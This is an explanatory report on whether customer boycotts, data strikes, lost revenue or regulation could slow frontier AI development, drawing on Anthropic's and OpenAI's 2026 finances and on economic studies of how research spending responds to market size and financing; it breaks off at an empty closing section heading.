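# Can lost users, revenue or data, or the costs of regulation, slow frontier AI development?

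## How could a loss of money, data or freedom to operate slow AI development?

A small number of companies make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and spend billions of dollars a year on making them more capable. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They face pressure from customers who cancel subscriptions, authors who sue over the use of their books, website owners who refuse to share their text, and governments that write rules or restrict chip sales. Whether any of this delays more capable models depends on what the developers need, what they can replace it with, and what their rivals do in the meantime.

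### What a frontier developer needs

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 30 countries helped guide, describes how developers make a model. They first collect and clean text, images and other material from across the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model picks up broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It needs less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and releases it to customers.

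A developer needs data, researchers and compute (computing work, and the chips and data centres that do it), plus the money to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues say pre-training is the stage most sensitive to policies on compute or training data, because it uses so much of both. They also report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A shortage of fresh web text would therefore affect a stage that matters somewhat less to current progress than it did a few years ago.

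AI developers use compute for inference, which is running trained models to answer users' requests, and for R&D, which includes experiments and training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, artificially generated training data, tests of ideas and models that OpenAI never released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate that final runs took 23 and 12 per cent. A developer short of money could therefore drop experiments and still release the model it had announced, so a slowdown might not be visible until the model after that.

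AI developers can use much more of their compute for research than for serving customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic uses one shared pool of chips for all of this work, and reports more customer demand than the pool can meet.

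When a customer joins a boycott, the developer loses revenue but frees the chips that served that customer. If another customer is waiting, the chips go to them and the developer loses little. Otherwise, the developer can use the chips for research. A boycott therefore need not reduce R&D compute at first, but the lost revenue makes it harder for the developer to pay for its next batch of chips.

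### What "slow" can mean

People who say a boycott or a law would slow AI may mean any of three outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

One way AI development can slow is that a given capability arrives later. If a model able to do a month of a software engineer's work arrives in June instead of January, AI has slowed by five months in this sense. However, the length of an interruption is a poor guide to the length of the delay it causes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in which capability research stops but chips keep accumulating, so research restarts with more compute than it had before. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a certain stretch of progress takes 18 months at full speed. Under those assumptions, a twelve-month pause at the start of the stretch delays its end by only a little over five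 months. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The catch-up also depends on the developer continuing to acquire chips during the pause, which a loss of money might prevent.

Another is a lower rate of progress, where the delay keeps growing. A level cut lowers an input once and leaves its growth rate unchanged. If a developer's research compute doubles every year and the developer loses a tenth of it, the developer falls about eight weeks behind its old schedule and stays eight weeks behind. A growth cut lowers the input's growth rate. If the same developer's compute starts doubling every two years, the developer is one year behind after two years and five years behind after ten. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a similar result for AI capabilities. In their model, halving the growth in R&D compute halves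 the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. They assume that AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone. A single wave of cancelled subscriptions looks like a level cut, unless it also deters investors who would have paid for next year's chips.

The remaining outcome is that one firm falls behind without delaying the frontier. If half of OpenAI's researchers left for Anthropic, OpenAI would certainly be slower, but the world's best model might arrive no later than before. Much of the news about a developer "in trouble" concerns only this kind of slowing. This slowing can matter a great deal to shareholders and to anyone who cares which company leads.

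### From a lost dollar to a later model

Outside pressure can delay the frontier only if it deprives the developer of revenue, data, chips, or the money and staff time that go into meeting a rule (its compliance cost), and the developer responds by doing less research. The developer can instead absorb the loss, with a smaller profit or a larger deficit, or raise money elsewhere. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could bring in as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which is about six times the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. A developer that can raise that much can lose many subscribers before it has to cut research.

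However, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its services, while its long-term compute contracts can require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Its income can therefore fall faster than its bills. A developer in that position keeps its chips for as long as it can pay for them, and may then have to cut its computing capacity suddenly.

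Next, less research has to mean slower progress. How much slower depends on the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research compute, which is the percentage change in pace that follows a one per cent change in compute. In Gan's scenario this elasticity is one half, so four times the compute only doubles the pace, and a developer that loses ten per cent of its research compute slows by about five per cent. With a higher elasticity, the same cut would slow progress more.

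Finally, rivals must not make up the difference. Leakage is the share of a reduction at one firm or in one country that others make up. If one developer runs 100 fewer experiments and its competitors run 60 more, funded by the customers it lost, leakage is 60 per cent. A protester in San Francisco in November 2026 told the news agency AFP that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does, as reported in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

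Leakage need not be large, because followers learn from leaders and have less to copy when leaders discover less. Denain and Wu describe followers learning through publications, rumours and training on the output of a leader's models. In Gan's scenario, 81 per cent of the initial progress of a follower six months behind comes from this kind of borrowing. That figure, too, comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

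The effects multiply along the way:

*slowing of the frontier = revenue lost × research lost per 1% of revenue × pace lost per 1% of research × share that rivals do not make up*

The table applies this to a hypothetical developer that sets the pace for the whole field and loses ten per cent of its revenue for a year.

| Invented case | Research lost per 1% of revenue | Pace lost per 1% of research | Share rivals do not make up | Slowing of the frontier | Delay after one year |
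|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link at full strength | 1% | 1% | 100% | 10% | about 36 days |
| Every link at half strength | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 1.25% | under 5 days |
| One weak link, the rest at full strength | 0.1% | 1% | 100% | 1% | under 4 days |

Three links at half strength shrink the effect nearly as much as one very weak link. Even if the boycott took half of the developer's revenue instead of a tenth, the delay with one very weak link would still be only about 18 days. If investors replaced every lost dollar, there would be no delay, however closely progress depends on research.

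Multiplying the links together simplifies real cases. When a user moves from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's loss is also Anthropic's gain, so the first and last links are not independent. Responses can also be disproportionate. A developer might barely react to a 10 per cent loss of revenue, while a 40 per cent loss could close its access to new funding and force deep cuts. Some pressures skip the early links. A limit on chips or electricity reduces compute directly, and new money helps only if the developer can buy capacity elsewhere. A law that forbids a training run restricts research directly, so a larger budget does not soften its effect.

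### Who wants the pressure, and what for

Safety campaigners want to slow AI down, unlike many of the people who urge others to cancel ChatGPT. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped to organise a march through London in February 2026, reports that more than 300 people took part to demand that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI. It described such support as a first step towards binding international regulation. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covered a later march, where one protester called for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems and several said they feared human extinction. The protesters in San Francisco wanted a treaty between the United States and China to ban AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. Demands like these apply to every developer at once, which makes sense for people who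 expect rivals to exploit any restraint by one firm.

People can support a boycott of AI because they think it is dangerous, without believing it will cause human extinction. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) says he is not very worried about extinction. He argues that the leading developers are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent, and that neither they nor the government have a serious plan for the risks. He calls for a boycott of all generative AI, so switching from one chatbot to another would not count.

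Others want regulation mainly to hold AI companies accountable. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, distrusts the executives who talk of a pause and calls for strict regulation that holds their companies responsible for past and future harm. Such rules might slow development or just make it more expensive.

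QuitGPT, the best-known boycott, has political aims. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. In February 2026, QuitGPT's website promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop donating to Donald Trump, the Republicans and the industry's political fund. Its organisers later also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They told the nonprofit Psst.org, in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, that "we are not an anti-AI movement". The website suggests alternatives that include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* calls the campaign "pro-alternatives rather than anti-AI". QuitGPT could therefore win all its demands while the customers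 it persuades keep paying frontier developers.

The podcaster Scott Galloway's campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, asks people to drop ten consumer technology companies because of the companies' influence over the economy and President Trump (Fortune, 2026). It is even further from a plan to slow AI.

A copyright suit by authors left Anthropic with $1.5 billion to pay, which DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* lists among the company's liabilities. When authors and other creators want a fee for future use, a rich developer can pay it and keep its access to their work. But if they refuse at any price, the developer may lose that work as training data. In a data strike, many people together withhold their data, or delete what they have already supplied, to weaken a system that learns from it. A developer cannot end a data strike simply by raising more money.

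## Who pays for frontier AI development?

Anthropic's customers now cover almost all of its costs. OpenAI's customers cover about half of its costs, and investors cover the rest. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising revenue, which doesn't depend on people paying for chatbots. Losing customers would therefore hurt some developers much sooner than others.

### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue. That share was 201 per cent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring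 revenues* (2026). After salaries, sales and other operating costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million.

The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can swap for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of what it owed those investors, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. Business Today (2026) mistakenly blamed the net loss largely on the cost of computing. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used over the same six months.

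In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) attributes the loss partly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. It also reports that customers wanted more than Anthropic's chips could supply, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. If some customers had left that quarter, Anthropic could have bought less of this expensive capacity.

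Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that customers who pay by use brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025 and subscriptions brought in $789 million. Subscriptions were thus about 17 per cent of the total. These categories only roughly separate businesses from consumers, since companies also buy subscriptions and individual programmers can pay by use. However, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80 per cent, which is consistent with these figures.

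Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than a tenth. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* adds that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. In the first half of the year, 48 per cent of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses add Claude to their existing accounts.

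### Savings and the November listing

Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion, but Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the June balance at $122 billion. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

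It then raised nearly as much again in a week. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the company also enlarged the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million, for a total of $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale had an option to buy 147 million more shares, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that they had used it in full.

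This option explains why some reports give $81.3 billion and others $93.5 billion. Anthropic did not receive all of either sum, because its founders sold some of their own shares. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the company's part at $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic at the same price. In total, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees, more than three times what customers had paid it in the first nine months of the year.

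According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), Anthropic has indicated that its Wall Street listing was probably its last share sale for the foreseeable future, since it is closer to making a profit and can borrow more easily now that its shares are publicly traded.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has signed contracts for far more computing than it uses today. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes one of the largest cloud contracts, in which Anthropic promises to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and to pay the difference if it uses less. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. The deals with Google and Microsoft have similar terms. Neither side can cancel the equipment leases with the chipmaker Broadcom, worth about $161 billion in rent, unless the other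 defaults.

The main exception is Anthropic's contract to use Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice after the contract's initial periods end in January and March 2027. The contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so if Anthropic needed to save money quickly, it would probably cut this contract first.

News reports give very different totals. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reported at least $518 billion, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The version Anthropic published in October left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts it described and got different answers. An amended filing in November put the total at about $895 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) gives the latest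 figure, $900.9 billion.

| Reported total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Deals with six partners in the confidential draft; about 80% non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts in the October prospectus; 70% non-cancellable |
| About $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal the October prospectus names, mixing minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates |
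| About $895 billion | Hindustan Times | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Asianet Newsable | The same measure in a later filing |

The totals grew partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts, but they also count different things. The tally of up to $807 billion includes $125 to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's. Anthropic's own total leaves out both because those deals don't set a dollar amount. Anthropic's total is still larger because it covers agreements that the prospectus doesn't describe individually.

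Whether lost revenue could slow Anthropic down depends more on when its payments fall due than on their total. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. Business Today puts the payments at more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has already ordered most of the chips that will arrive next year. A fall in revenue today would mainly affect later orders.

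### How long could Anthropic last without customers?

If every customer had left on 30 September 2026 and Anthropic had already received the money from its November share sales, it would have held about $250 billion. That is three and a half times the $70.7 billion of payments due within a year. Without the November money, its savings would have covered those payments almost twice.

The payments grow after that. If Anthropic owes about $450 billion by the end of 2030 and spreads the payments after the first year evenly, it would pay nearly $10 billion a month. The $250 billion would then last about two and a half years, until the spring of 2029.

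Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) puts total operating costs in the third quarter at $17.5 billion. The growth figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) imply that compute and infrastructure made up about $9.8 billion of this. Without compute and the $2 billion donation charge, costs come to about $5.7 billion a quarter, or $23 billion a year. This overstates what Anthropic would have to pay if it had no customers, because it includes pay in shares and the fees cloud companies take on each sale. The table uses this figure anyway, to be cautious, and revenue is assumed to stay at its third-quarter pace unless customers leave.

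| Case | Revenue over 12 months | Compute and lease payments due | Other costs, at most | Savings left from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue at all | 0 | $70.7 billion | $23 billion | $156 billion |
| Revenue down by a tenth | $61 billion | $70.7 billion | $23 billion | $217 billion |
| Revenue unchanged | $68 billion | $70.7 billion | $23 billion | $224 billion |

A boycott that cut Anthropic's revenue by a tenth for a year would cost it about $7 billion, less than 3 per cent of its savings. If the cut were permanent and revenue never grew again, the savings would run out around the middle of 2030. Without a boycott, but with revenue still stuck at its third-quarter pace, they would last only about four months longer, until late 2030.

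Anthropic can easily absorb a cut in the level of its revenue, but a cut in its revenue growth could ruin it. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying early in 2026 that a developer could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of the tenfold it had planned for. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Even at that rate, Digitec calculates, revenue would reach about $200 billion over the next four quarters.

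These calculations leave out how investors and lenders would react. A company that lost all of its customers could not borrow, and one that lost a tenth of them might have to pay more to borrow. The calculations also leave out what Anthropic would choose to cut long before the money ran out, and those cuts may matter more for the pace of research.

### OpenAI's customers and investors

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so nearly everything known about its finances comes from investor presentations and people who spoke to journalists anonymously. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites one unnamed person for the company's third-quarter revenue, although other outlets reported the same figure. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026),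 which means it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. But OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from business customers, according to its president, Greg Brockman, as reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI says that advertising, which it introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026, now brings in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year.

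OpenAI's latest run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter. The report attributes this largely to a lukewarm reception for the company's newest model, GPT-6.2.

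An earlier and widely repeated figure of $70 billion was wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) traces the error to investors who assumed that OpenAI's run rate had been $40 billion in August, then added 70 per cent when they heard that revenue had grown by that much. They had calculated the run rate using Anthropic's method, which differs from OpenAI's. Comparing the two companies' revenue is also risky because Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue when a cloud company resells Claude, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some resales of its own models.

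OpenAI plans to keep spending more than it earns. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue of $105 billion. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it can spend all of that, it can burn cash at the planned rate for about three years.

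However, the plan leaves less room for error than Anthropic's. If OpenAI's 2027 revenue were a tenth below forecast and its costs stayed the same, investors would have to cover about $50 billion instead of $40 billion, a quarter more than planned. Investors have already become more cautious. OpenAI recently reduced both the size of its funding round and the valuation it was asking for, though it still raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

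### Google, Meta and other companies with older businesses

Google and Meta earn most of their money by selling advertisements, so they don't have to persuade investors that a chatbot will pay for itself. A person who cancels a Gemini subscription doesn't reduce Google's advertising income. That income would fall only if people stopped using the search engine or YouTube, or if advertisers left.

Companies that earn most of their money outside AI have very large budgets compared with a company that only sells AI. Microsoft, which earns most of its money from software and cloud services, spent nearly $35 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the third quarter of 2025 alone, nearly half of it on chips, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). This is more than Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

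Even so, some of these companies now want more money than their older businesses bring in. Hindustan Times reported that Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion in the week of Anthropic's filing. Investors who lost faith in AI could put some pressure on Meta too, though it would still have its advertising revenue.

### Suppliers that invest, and lenders

Many of the companies that sell computing to AI developers also invest in them. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, much of it running on Nvidia's chips (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*). Critics call such deals circular because some of the investment goes back to the investor as payment.

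Anthropic's largest suppliers are also among its largest owners. Google has invested about $23 billion and Amazon about $18 billion. After the listing, Google held 13.7 per cent of the company and Amazon 14.7 per cent, worth roughly $147 billion and $159 billion at the listing price. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing all make chips or sell computing: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. If a boycott put Anthropic in difficulty, these companies could lose both an investment and a customer. They would have good reason to lend it more money, and Google could do so from advertising revenue unaffected by the boycott.

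This help has conditions, some of which depend on growth. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, each of which requires Anthropic to reach a certain computing capacity. Google's further $20 billion depends on performance targets. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it pay for leased equipment. The interest rate is usually 9 per cent but rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom could then also convert the debt into shares at a 15 per cent discount, at the expense of other shareholders. A loss of customers would therefore make this loan more expensive at a time when Anthropic needed the money more.

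Lenders also pay for Anthropic's chips indirectly. In these deals, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day of Anthropic's filing. If Anthropic stops paying rent under the second deal, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom makes up part of any shortfall, up to $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that guarantees like this may protect each lender while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

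Anthropic can also borrow in the ordinary way, but it won't do so especially cheaply. The investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to place Anthropic just short of investment grade, the level at which lenders consider a company fairly safe. Anthropic would then pay higher interest than Google or Microsoft, and bad news about its revenue could raise the rate further.

### How much of this can an ordinary subscriber touch?

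Of the frontier developers, OpenAI depends most on individual subscribers. If businesses supply more than half of its $50 billion run rate and advertising supplies $3 billion, individual subscriptions bring in at most about $22 billion a year, or about $220 for each of its 100 million paying users. A million cancellations would cost OpenAI roughly $220 million a year, or 0.5% of the cash it expects to use up in 2026. Ten million would cost roughly $2.2 billion a year and might also worry investors whose money OpenAI needs. The great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. When they leave, OpenAI can no longer show them ads, but it also saves the cost of answering them.

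At Google and Meta, the share is close to zero for someone who only cancels an AI subscription. It is larger for someone who also gives up the company's other products, as the Resist and Unsubscribe campaign suggests. But that person mostly takes away advertising views, and advertisers can often show the same advertisement to someone else.

Anthropic is in between. If subscriptions still made up 17 per cent of its revenue, as in 2025, they would have brought in about $5.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and $117.6 billion that November. Subscriptions would then be less than 3 per cent of the money from customers and these share sales combined, and some subscribers are businesses. The five largest customers paid Anthropic an average of about $1.7 billion each over those nine months. Losing one of them would reduce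 revenue by about as much as losing nine million people who pay $20 a month.

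## How much does research fall when revenue or investors' confidence falls?

A developer that loses revenue has to cut research if it runs out of cash, and may cut it sooner if it expects to earn less in future. Economists have measured both effects in other industries. Around 2000, research at young American technology companies rose and fell with the money they could raise from shareholders, while research at established ones changed little. In pharmaceuticals, when a market grows by 10 per cent, companies introduce between 2 and 10 per cent more new drugs for it, depending on the study.

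### Current revenue and expected revenue

When a company decides whether to start a research project, it compares the cost with what it expects to earn from the result. If it could always raise money at a fair price, its current revenue wouldn't matter. Even a company with no sales could pay for any project that investors expected to succeed.

Money from outside often costs a company more than money it already has. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen (2010), in *Do Financing Constraints Matter for R&D?*, explain why this is especially true of research. Outsiders struggle to judge whether cutting-edge research will work, and a company may keep the details secret so that rivals can't copy it. Research also leaves little that a lender could seize and sell, though this is less of a problem for AI developers because they have chips that lenders can seize.

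Current revenue also affects how much money a developer can raise, because investors use it to predict future revenue. Suppose two AI developers each lose $1 billion, one because a fire closed a data centre and the other because customers moved to a rival. Investors would probably expect the developer that had the fire to recover, so it could raise money from them to cover the loss. They might expect the one that lost customers to keep losing them, and refuse to replace the money or ask for a larger share of the company in return.

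A developer that depends on investors can therefore lose a lot of revenue without cutting research if investors think the loss is temporary. It may also have to cut research before losing any revenue if investors expect customers to leave later. A boycott could affect research more by lowering investors' expectations of next year's sales than by reducing this year's revenue.

### New drugs and the size of their markets

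A good drug creates its own market, so a large market doesn't prove that expected revenue attracted the research. To separate cause from effect, economists look for changes in market size that research didn't cause, such as growth from an ageing population.

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used the ageing of the baby boomers, the unusually large generation born in the United States after the Second World War, to test whether companies bring out more new drugs when the potential market grows. Acemoglu and Linn calculated how the market for each kind of drug would have changed as the population aged and incomes grew, if people of each age had kept using the same amount of each kind. They compared this with the drugs that American regulators approved over about 30 years. Companies brought out fewer new drugs of the kinds that young people mostly use, and more of the kinds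 that middle-aged people use.

When the potential market for a kind of drug grew by 1 per cent, the number of new drugs, excluding generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired), rose by about 4 per cent. Actual spending also rose by about 4 per cent, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in line with spending, an elasticity of about one.

This is close to what Acemoglu and Linn expected from a simple model. In the model, the company with the best drug takes the whole market until someone invents a better one. Companies keep adding research until the expected reward only just covers the cost, which gives:

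*research spending = yearly profit from owning the best drug − interest rate ÷ research productivity*

Research productivity here means the number of new drugs a company can expect per dollar of research. If the yearly profit is $100 million and the last term comes to $20 million, companies spend $80 million a year on research. If the profit falls by a tenth, they spend $70 million, or 12.5 per cent less. A higher interest rate also reduces research, because companies pay for it now and earn the profit later.

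Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. A market that grew by 10 per cent would gain only about 2.3 per cent more new drugs (an elasticity of 0.23). They estimated each drug's lifetime revenue from sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. To isolate changes in demand that research hadn't caused, they used population, national income and deaths from the diseases each group of drugs treats.

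The figure of 0.23 is an average of separate estimates for different groups of drugs. When Dubois and colleagues assumed that every group had the same elasticity, their estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, and they preferred an estimate of about 0.10. They also calculated that one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra lifetime revenue. This is plausible, since developing a drug costs around $800 million to $1 billion, and production and marketing take up about half of the revenue.

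### Why the two estimates differ

Measured against actual spending, the earlier study's elasticity is about 1, roughly four times the estimate by Dubois and colleagues. They compare their result with the earlier study's elasticity of 4, which is about seventeen times theirs, but that figure refers to the potential market.

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in the data. The earlier estimate relies mainly on the United States, where drug companies may earn higher margins than elsewhere. It also counts new versions of existing drugs, while Dubois and colleagues count only drugs with a new active ingredient. This difference in counting probably explains little of the gap, because Acemoglu and Linn found a response at least as strong when they too counted only drugs with new active ingredients.

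The economists also disagree about how drug companies compete. Dubois and colleagues argue that several drugs for the same disease usually share the market. In their model, four times as many potential patients support only twice as many drugs, because competition pushes prices down. But lower prices also limit revenue, so they can't explain why the number of drugs rises more slowly than revenue. That happens only if each additional drug costs more to develop than the last. Costs may rise because companies have already found the easiest drugs, or because regulators demand more expensive trials.

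If drugs are becoming more expensive to develop, research spending can respond strongly to revenue while the number of new drugs responds weakly. In the model of Dubois and colleagues, companies keep entering the market until their costs absorb all the revenue, so development spending rises and falls in proportion to revenue. The elasticity of 0.23 thus combines how much research companies cut when they expect less revenue with how much less they discover as a result. Using 0.23 for the fall in AI research, and then reducing it again because progress falls by less than research does, would count the second effect twice.

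Early clinical trials, a step towards a new drug, can respond much more strongly to market size. In 2006 the United States began to subsidise prescription drugs for elderly and disabled people through Medicare Part D. Blume-Kohout and Sood, whose work Dubois and colleagues review, found that when a market grew by 1 per cent, the number of early trials rose by 2.8 per cent. Many of these trials presumably never led to a drug.

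### What does not carry over from drugs to AI

The drug estimates show how companies move research from one kind of drug to another. If the market for heart drugs shrinks, a company can put more money into cancer drugs. Dubois and colleagues exclude changes that affect all drugs in the same period, so their estimate can't show what would happen to research if the whole industry lost revenue. An AI developer that loses chatbot subscribers can likewise concentrate on programming tools for businesses. But the same general model often underlies both products, so much of the research that made the chatbot better would continue.

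Drug companies also plan much further ahead than AI developers. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies respond to the markets they expect in 10 to 20 years. One bad year of sales hardly changes such a forecast. AI developers release new models every few months and can change their plans faster, so they may respond more to recent sales.

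A drug company that stops research can keep earning from its existing drugs for a while, because a patent protects a drug for up to 20 years. The best AI model may lose its lead within months, so an AI developer that stops research could quickly lose its remaining customers to a better model. The developer therefore has a strong reason to cut advertising or free services before research. It can also use the chips that served departing customers for research, which a drug company can't do with its factories.

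These differences push in opposite directions, so an elasticity between 0.2 and 1 is at best a rough guide to how AI progress would respond to a smaller market.

### Cash and shares in the research boom of the 1990s

Studies of technology companies deal more directly with a sudden shortage of money. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) studied the rapid growth of American companies' research spending in the 1990s. They estimated how research spending at high-tech companies responded to cash flow (the money a company's operations bring in) and to money from selling shares. Both affected research spending at young companies, but neither had a significant effect at mature ones. The effects at young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s growth.

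Brown and Petersen (2007), in *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, tested the same idea on the crash that followed. In six industries, including drugs, computers and communications equipment, they compared companies that had joined the stock market since 1970 with those already established by then. The newer companies' research rose and fell with the money they raised from shares, while research at the established companies changed little.

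Investors and researchers might both have been responding to the same bad news about technology, in which case the newer companies would have cut research even with plenty of money. This is less likely because the established companies worked in the same industries and mostly kept their research going, although they could have had safer products.

By 2000, the newer companies did more than half of all research in five of the six industries, so these cuts affected more than a few small companies. Fast-growing companies that depend on shareholders can therefore be very important to an industry's progress, even when the established companies are secure.

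### Savings and the cost of stopping research

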